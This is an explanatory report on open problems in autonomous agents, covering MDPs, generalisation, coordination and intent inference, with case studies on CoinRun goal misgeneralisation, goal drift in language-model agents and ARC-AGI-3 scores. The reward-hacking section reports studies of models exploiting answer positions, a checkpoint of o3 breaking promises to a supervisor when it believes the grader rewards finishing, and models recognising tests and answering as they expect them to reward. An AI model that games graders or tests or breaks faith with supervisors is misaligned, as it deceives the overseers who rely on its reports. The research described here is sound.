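# Open problems in autonomous agents: what language-model systems have solved and what remains

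## What autonomous agents are and which difficulties the field set out to solve

An autonomous agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions and pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Artificial intelligence researchers have aimed to build such systems since the field began in the mid-twentieth century, but they never settled on a definition. In *Intelligent agents*, an early survey, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI.

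The stock example of an agent is a thermostat, which Wooldridge uses in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* while admitting that it is overused. Its environment is a room, its observation is a sensor reading of either "too cold" or "temperature OK", and its actions are turning the heating on and off. Its policy, the rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action, is to heat if the room is too cold and stop if it is not. Even here an action can fail. If someone leaves the door open, the heater runs and the room stays cold.

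A reward is a number that scores what happens after an action. The thermostat needs none, because an engineer wrote its two rules directly. The engineer could instead have given a heating controller a reward of minus one for every minute the room is off temperature and let it find its own policy. Researchers write this kind of problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a distribution over starting states. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Often the agent sees only part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A good policy then usually has to use earlier observations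 as well as the latest one.

Wooldridge and Jennings listed autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability as the marks of an agent. Wooldridge's chapter uses the last three to distinguish intelligent agents from simple devices such as thermostats. An intelligent agent must respond in time to changes around it (reactive), take the initiative toward its goals (proactive), and deal with other agents, including people, to reach them (social). It is easy to build a system that only reacts, or one that only pursues a goal, as ordinary computer procedures do. Combining the two is hard because the agent must reconsider its plans often enough to drop those that no longer make sense, but not so often that it never finishes one. In experiments that Wooldridge describes, Kinny and Georgeff found that agents that never reconsidered did better when the environment changed slowly, while cautious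 agents, which reconsidered often, tended to do better when it changed fast. Wooldridge uses social ability to mean negotiating and cooperating with others who have their own goals, not just exchanging data.

### Three ways of building an agent

The oldest approach is to write the agent's knowledge and rules by hand. Its best-known form is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people commit to plans. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes all three as data structures. Beliefs hold information about the environment, desires hold objectives (which may conflict), and intentions hold the course of action the agent has committed to. In each cycle, the program reads new events, generates options, adds some of them to its intentions, carries out the next action, and drops any intention that has succeeded or become impossible.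 The options come from a library of hand-written plans, each with a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a list of steps.

Rao and Georgeff's main example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and several with global jobs, such as a sequencer that set the landing order. The sequencer kept to its chosen order until every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer make its slot, rather than starting again each time the wind shifted. This addressed the problem of when to reconsider a plan, but it worked because engineers knew the domain well enough to write the plans. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) write in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that engineers can trace every step of reasoning based on hand-built knowledge, but that such systems fail as soon as a situation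 falls outside their rules, and that collecting rules from experts never scaled.

Reinforcement learning needs no plan library. The agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward, dividing its effort between actions that have worked before and actions it has yet to try. With neural networks as policies, this method produced agents that learned Atari video games from screen pixels and others that mastered Go. However, each agent learned its task from scratch, which required a great deal of training, and its skill often did not transfer to other tasks.

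A language-model agent uses a large language model, a network trained on enormous amounts of text, to make decisions, call tools and read the results. It does not need a plan library or new training for each task. Its knowledge is very broad but is stored in the network's weights, where engineers cannot easily inspect it or correct a single fact. Bădică and colleagues note that adding a fact to an older system permanently changed its database, whereas a fact typed into a language model's prompt lasts only for the session. They also worry that the people building these agents are neglecting decades of work on multi-agent systems.

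### One turn of the language-model loop

A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using a small request to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a description of each tool, rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call. Here it calls the shell, the program that runs typed commands, with a command that prints README.md. The harness runs the command, appends the call and the file's text to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.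 The model can then make another call, for instance to edit the file, and may continue for hundreds of calls. The turn ends when the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call, such as a note that the diagram is in place. If the user replies that the diagram lacks something, a new turn starts with the whole history in the prompt.

In the older vocabulary, the file's text is an observation, the tool call is an action, and the model and harness together make up the policy. The loop has no reward. Developers may use rewards when they train the model, but an agent working on someone's project must rely mainly on what that person tells it.

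The prompt also serves as working memory, and its size is limited by the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from there. Any detail left out of the shorter version is lost unless the agent can look it up again.

### Generalisation

Generalisation means performing well in situations that differ from those met in training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers a strict version, in which the agent gets no extra training and no data from the new situations before the test. Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, is a typical benchmark. Researchers train an agent on 200 levels of a game and then test it on the full range. The generalisation gap is the difference between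 the agent's average scores on the training levels and on the test levels. This gap can mislead, since an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both and has a gap of zero. For a long time much of the field did not measure the gap, because the popular benchmarks tested agents on the same environment they had trained in. When researchers altered those environments slightly, policies did badly, and often a new random seed alone made them fail.

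*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why generalization is harder for agents than for, say, image classifiers with the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so map-reading earns more reward and standard training selects it. In new zoos the robot will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, it would have done better to peek.

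The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot doesn't have enough experience to be sure how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues show that acting as well as possible in new situations therefore amounts to solving a POMDP, even when the original problem is fully observable. The agent cannot observe which of the many environments consistent with its training it is in.

They also tested the idea on a simple task in which an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong guess and could keep guessing. A standard algorithm learned one fixed answer per picture, so when its first guess at a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating it. A variant that worked down its list of candidates performed identically in training and better on new pictures. In principle, language-model agents have an advantage here because their failed attempts stay in the prompt,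 so the next attempt can differ.

### Coordination

In *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, Jennings describes coordination as reasoning about one's own actions and the expected actions of others so that the group behaves coherently, and considers it perhaps the key problem in distributed artificial intelligence. For example, two people walking toward each other in a narrow corridor will pass if both step to their left or both step to their right, but collide if one steps left and the other right. Neither has any reason to prefer a side, so careful thought does not help. They need to talk or share a convention, an arbitrary rule that works only if everyone follows it. Agents that train together can develop their own conventions, which may be useless with a partner that trained elsewhere.

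Communication does not remove the whole difficulty of coordination, because agents that each see part of a situation may be unable to share everything in time. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for two or more such agents over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Each agent has to act on its own history of observations, and a good joint plan must work for every combination of histories that might arise. This is a worst-case result, and agents may still be able to coordinate in everyday situations, as people do.

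### Intent inference

Intent inference means working out what a person or agent wants from their words, actions and circumstances. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to clean up a project folder. The user probably wants it to delete temporary files but not the only copy of last month's results, and the request mentions neither. The request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the agent needs to carry it out as the user wants.

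Much of the older research inferred goals from actions instead of words. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and calculates a reward function that would explain it. This is difficult because the same behaviour fits many goals. For example, someone who loses at chess may be a poor player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. Albrecht and Stone's 2018 survey covers methods for modelling other agents more broadly.

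In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a person's behaviour alone does not determine their preferences. They treat behaviour π as the result of a reward function R and a planner p, the mixture of reasoning and bias that turns goals into actions, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees only π, and for any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour. The person might want nothing and simply act this way. They might want to take each action they take and choose perfectly, or want the opposite and always choose what they want least. Watching for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

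Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to break such a tie, fails as well. The absurd explanations are among the simplest, and any sensible one has a rival of similar complexity with the goals reversed. (The argument is partly informal, because how simple an explanation is depends on the programming language used to describe it.) An observer therefore has to assume something about what people want or how they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people evidently share such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A language model trained on human writing may have absorbed many of them, which seems the best reason to expect language-model agents to do better here than earlier systems did. They could still apply the wrong assumption to a particular user's folder.

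### Open problems in 2026 and the choice of cases

Memory and long tasks can complicate any of these difficulties, and this report discusses them in the cases where they arise. Some researchers would give them more prominence. One list of open challenges from the spring of 2026 consists of long-horizon planning, memory, and interaction among agents. According to that list, language-model agents have critical limitations on tasks that take more than about a thousand steps, or hours to days, because errors compound. Their memory systems retrieve text that resembles the current problem but miss causal relationships. In groups, one agent's mistake spreads to the others, and the messages between them take up too much of the context. Agents changed quickly during 2026, so this assessment may be out of date. The cases on freelance projects and on large teams test it fairly directly.

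The ten cases are games, benchmarks, deployed systems, one incident and a set of audits. Three mainly concern generalisation, three coordination and three intent inference, while the audits concern the reliability of the tests themselves. The cases are useful because each makes an old difficulty concrete enough to say what a solution would look like. They are not a random sample, so counting the successes among them would mean little.

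A single success would not show that a difficulty has been solved, either. Kirk and colleagues stress that generalisation is a class of problems, and that a method which improves it in one setting could harm it in another. An agent that has learned to stack blocks may cope with blocks of a new colour but fail to build a tower taller than any it built in training. The same caution seems right for coordination, where the next partner may follow other conventions, and for intent inference, where the next user may want something else. A score also applies only to one model in one harness under one set of conditions. It can be too high because the test questions were in the model's training data, so some benchmark designers keep a held-out test that developers never see.

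## CoinRun: an agent that keeps its skill and pursues the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at OpenAI built to measure how well reinforcement-learning agents generalise. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

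A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically endless. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. They trained another agent on a new level every episode, about two million in all. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with a three-layer network and by agents with a deeper one.

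| Levels in training | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| No limit | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, the agents solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. This is overfitting, which means learning the particular training cases instead of something that carries over to others. An agent that has memorised when to jump on each of 100 levels scores as well in training as one that has learned to jump when an obstacle is near, so only testing on new levels can distinguish them. With 16,000 training levels, the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on the ones it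 had trained on. Standard remedies for overfitting in image classifiers also helped, but adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of them.

CoinRun became the first of the sixteen games in the Procgen benchmark. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found overfitting in almost all of the games, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The researchers also imitated the older practice of training on a fixed sequence of levels, as in Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but randomising the sequence revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

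The deeper network's 98% on new CoinRun levels looks like success by this measure, but the coin was still at the far right in every one of those levels.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation when it keeps a learned skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

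To see why training could not prevent this, suppose that one agent has learned to reach the coin and another to reach the end. On every training level the two places coincide, so both agents succeed and earn the same reward. The training algorithm adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions earn. Since no level ever paid more for seeking the coin than for seeking the end, no adjustment could favour the coin. The outcome then depended on which rule the network learned more easily, and running right doesn't even require recognising a coin. Another million levels of the same kind would have repeated the same coincidence. (An observer who infers a person's goal from their behaviour faces a similar ambiguity, which the Minecraft case takes up.)

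A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how often agents got the moved coin. The standard agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way, so an agent can pick it up in passing. The small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava, and the standard agent ran right past coins that it could have collected.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall where the coin used to be. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different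 substitutes for the coin.

An agent can score low because it is incompetent or because it is competently pursuing the wrong goal, and Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish the two. They compare two explanations of a path τ that the agent took. If the agent was pursuing some reward function R, the path has probability p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the possible reward functions, where η(R) is how plausible R was beforehand. If the agent was a "device" following a fixed rule d with no goal, the path has probability p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over the possible rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average. In a small grid world, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position and 0.07 for the path of a policy that got lost. The sums are impractical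 to compute for a game like CoinRun, so the evidence there is still the agent's visible behaviour.

The distinction matters because making an agent more capable may not correct its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of the world and a model of reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model only makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

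### How much variety is enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often at test time, and more randomisation helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coin over only the last 20% of the level during training, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

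This works if the designer knows which coincidence to break. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and training levels held twice as many chests as keys. When test levels reversed that ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, although half were useless. A designer could easily have overlooked the ratio. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to automate part of the search, by favouring training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These tend to be situations where pursuing the substitute goal fails to achieve the real one. The method reduces the problem, but it can only use situations that the level generator can produce.

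It would also help to predict which substitute an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and found that shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes.

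Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the chance that an agent would choose A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Preferences learned in the first stage of training often persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. Companies also train language models in several stages, so a substitute goal learned early could plausibly persist despite later correction, though results from a maze agent are weak evidence for that.

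### Stating the goal in words

These findings may not apply to language-model agents. The CoinRun agent received only pixels and rewards, whereas a person can tell a language model to collect the coin wherever it is. This instruction removes the ambiguity about the goal, provided the model follows it.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, used a simulated investment fund to test for goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. In the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input, they told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no order to switch. The drift score is the share of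 the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four 2024 models drifted to some degree. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with one to minimise emissions. A more forceful prompt containing the words "your one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting.

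Newer models largely pass this test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a modified version with a forceful prompt on 2025 models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found practically no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. The earlier model's history seems to have served as an example to copy here, although a history of failed attempts in the prompt can also help an agent correct itself.

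The size of the effect depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the instruction was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, most models recovered from the same kind of takeover. Some apparent drift came from unclear wording. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt spelled out that it should use its whole budget, including existing shares. In all these tests, the model chooses between two goals and the right choice is fairly obvious, which makes them easier than most real work.

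Agents follow a stated goal less reliably when it conflicts with something the model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and a written rule to follow throughout. One rule was to favour speed by reusing a stored login check instead of repeating it, while the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. It showed little drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed the speed rule, though Haiku drifted from others.

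The rule came from the agent's operator, whereas anyone able to edit the code could have written the comments, though one might well still prefer an agent that refuses to weaken security. Developers try to catch drift with explicit plans and a check before the agent finishes. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the check may come only after the agent has wasted much effort, and drift is hard to spot earlier because each step looks reasonable on its own.

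### When training rewards a substitute

Training has already shaped a language model before it receives a written instruction. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early example from Shah and colleagues, in which DeepMind's language model Gopher evaluated arithmetic expressions and produced questions to obtain any missing values, but did so even when no values were missing.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment similar to CoinRun on language models. They trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then shuffled the options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. The models had kept at least some of their mathematical skill. By one automated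 judge's count, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the right answer but picked a wrong option in about two thirds of all cases. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that only compared numbers. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy. Further training with shuffled options repaired some models but not others, and two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on questions from other subjects.

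The substitute goal can also override an explicit request. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers placed in a box, then asked it to put the answer after four hash marks instead. The model had followed that request 95% of the time before this training. In four of five training runs, compliance fell by between 35 and 74 percentage points, almost always because the model still used the box. In the fifth, it rose slightly. The models were small and the test only concerned formatting, but the request was clear and the model had been able to follow it.

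A related but different fault became public in 2026, when several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to text mentioning such creatures. OpenAI's reward was wrong, so mentioning goblins scored well, whereas CoinRun's reward was correct throughout, and an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on it.

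The hardest substitute goal to remove may be the reward process itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

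A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of this belief grew during training. These results are from o3 before safety training and do not show how the released model behaves.

More varied training worked for the coin but may fail here. A designer can move the coin away from the end of the level, but cannot easily create a training example in which doing what the grader rewards scores lower than doing what the developers want, because the grader sets the scores. If the grader judges correctly, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers receive the same scores on every example.

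### What would count as a solution

The difficulty would be solved if agents still pursued the intended goal after researchers removed every cue that accompanied it in training. An agent that has only seen coins at the end of a level cannot be expected to know whether its designers meant the coin or the end of the level, so a fair test must convey the goal another way, usually in words. (ARC-AGI-3, the next case, does not state the goal even in words.) Researchers would then remove the cues: the coin's usual position, the usual answer format, a history of correct actions, and the belief that a grader is watching.

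The larger Qwen2.5 models withstood the removal of one cue, and GPT-5.1 kept to its goal when given a bad history. Neither result tests reliance on the grader, a cue that is especially hard to remove because, as Højmark and colleagues found, models sometimes recognise such an experiment as a test and choose the answer they expect it to reward. A convincing result would need people outside the developer to choose the cues and keep them secret until the test, since developers can train a model not to rely on any cue they have already noticed.

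## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A CoinRun agent practised on hundreds or thousands of levels before its test, but an agent in ARC-AGI-3 meets each game for the first time during the test. Nobody tells it the rules, what the controls do or how to win, so it has to work these out by playing.

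The benchmark grew out of a 2019 proposal by François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the Foundation, to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of how well it performs any particular one. Developers can achieve high performance at a single task by using enough training data. A Go program may beat every human after playing millions of games against itself, but a person can learn to play an unfamiliar board game passably in an evening. The Foundation similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

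Chollet's original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept this format but required more steps of reasoning. The designers made every puzzle different, hoping to make memorising useless.

That protection weakened as models improved. The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a check of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt represented colours only as numbers, but the model reasoned about green and magenta squares, using the benchmark's colour code, which the prompt never mentioned. The Foundation suspects that labs, deliberately or not, had trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the models had little left to work out during the test.

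### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The game waits for the player's next action, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a player choosing actions at random sometimes wins it, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

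*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that in FT09, one of the public games, small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. A new player sees only a board of coloured squares. The player might click on one, notice a change, and suspect that the small patterns are instructions.

The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". A player can rely only on very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and things fall. It benefits from using some early actions to find out what kind of game it is in, much as the zookeeper robot in Ghosh and colleagues' example benefits from looking through the enclosure windows.

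The Foundation published 25 of the games and held back 110. It uses 55 of these, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the other 55 for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics. A high score on the public games therefore means little. The Foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

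The Foundation paid 486 members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person does much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

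### Scoring by the number of actions

A player's score depends on how few actions it needs, because this is how the Foundation measures the efficiency of learning. The human baseline h for a level is the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. If the agent completes the level in a actions, its level score is

S = (h / a)²

up to a cap that limits the credit for beating the baseline. A level it doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game with n levels is a weighted average in which later levels count more:

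E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

E also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent cannot make up for failing late levels by being very quick on early ones. The final score is the average of E over all games.

Suppose the baseline for the fourth level of a six-level game is 20 actions and an agent takes 40. The level score is (20/40)² = 0.25. The fourth level has a weight of 4/21, so it adds about 4.8 percentage points to the game's score, out of a possible 19. With 25 actions, the level score would have been 0.64 and the level would have added 12.2 points. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that wins by trial and error earns very little. The Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions, when finishing the level would earn only about 4% of its full score.

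This formula does not penalize an agent for reasoning for an hour, or running a thousand simulations on its own computer, before it presses a key. It uses actions as a proxy for data, time, computation and risk together, a choice the technical report calls an "opinionated decision."

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four leading models, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In a preview contest the previous summer, a small neural network had scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning which actions changed the screen and trying those first. The games differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the leading models evidently gained little from their much broader knowledge.

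The next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation staff reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. They wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but not its purpose in the game. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Opus had found how to turn the container by its fourth action and how to dip it by its sixth, but it never combined the two. The models also misidentified the games as ones they had seen before, including Tetris, Frogger and CoinRun, and wasted actions testing rules from those games.

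Even winning a level could mislead the models. Opus cleared the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level was easy and fit both the false rule and the true one, just as CoinRun's training levels fit both goals. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

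Opus settled on a theory too early, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to it. In a game about mirrored movement, for example, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

Scores rose quickly from July. The table gives results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. Most of the figures come from the Foundation's list in ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard-harness figures for October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

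| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

(The Foundation's list does not name the harness for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the figure is presumably from the adapter, like the others in that column.)

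### Why memory changed the scores

The two harnesses differ in what they keep between actions. Before answering, a modern language model usually writes out reasoning that the user does not see. The standard harness keeps the model's moves and the notes in its visible replies but discards this hidden reasoning after every action. The version that OpenAI examined in July also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model had access to at most 42 past frames.

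The standard harness therefore removed much of the benefit of having earlier attempts in the prompt. Ten moves after pressing a key, GPT-5.6 Sol still had a record of the keypress and perhaps a short remark about it, but not the plan behind it, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. This may also partly explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening settled questions.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, is Codex's way of shortening a long history. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

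The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score was on the harder hidden games. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games with the standard harness, so it was slightly ahead even without the extra settings.

Chollet replied that general settings are fair if they are available to every customer and testers report them along with the cost, but that a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format is not allowed. The Foundation now publishes both kinds of score. Its Provider Adapter harness retains the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

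ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, they ranged from 96.7%, with no reasoning effort, to 99.9%. Remembering earlier work seems to have mattered far more than thinking longer about each move. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The best one cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

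This explanation fits an odd result with the standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. A model that does not reason privately may put more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. The Foundation does not offer this explanation for the result, and other causes are possible.

Memory explains only part of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially the same two settings in July but scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. The standard score on hidden games also rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. A better model and a better harness each made a large difference, and the near-perfect scores required both.

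### How Astra keeps track of a game

Astra condenses the game into its own shorthand as it plays. In one game with extending arms, its notes included the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the arms of colours 8 and 10. Other lines recorded which cell to click for each control, or listed the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models take such notes, but Astra's were unusually precise and compact.

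Notes of this kind amount to a world model, a representation of the environment that lets an agent predict what an action will do before taking it. Opus 4.7 had the separate facts about turning and dipping the container but no model connecting them to the target. An agent with a correct world model can use it to test plans and find mistakes without taking any actions.

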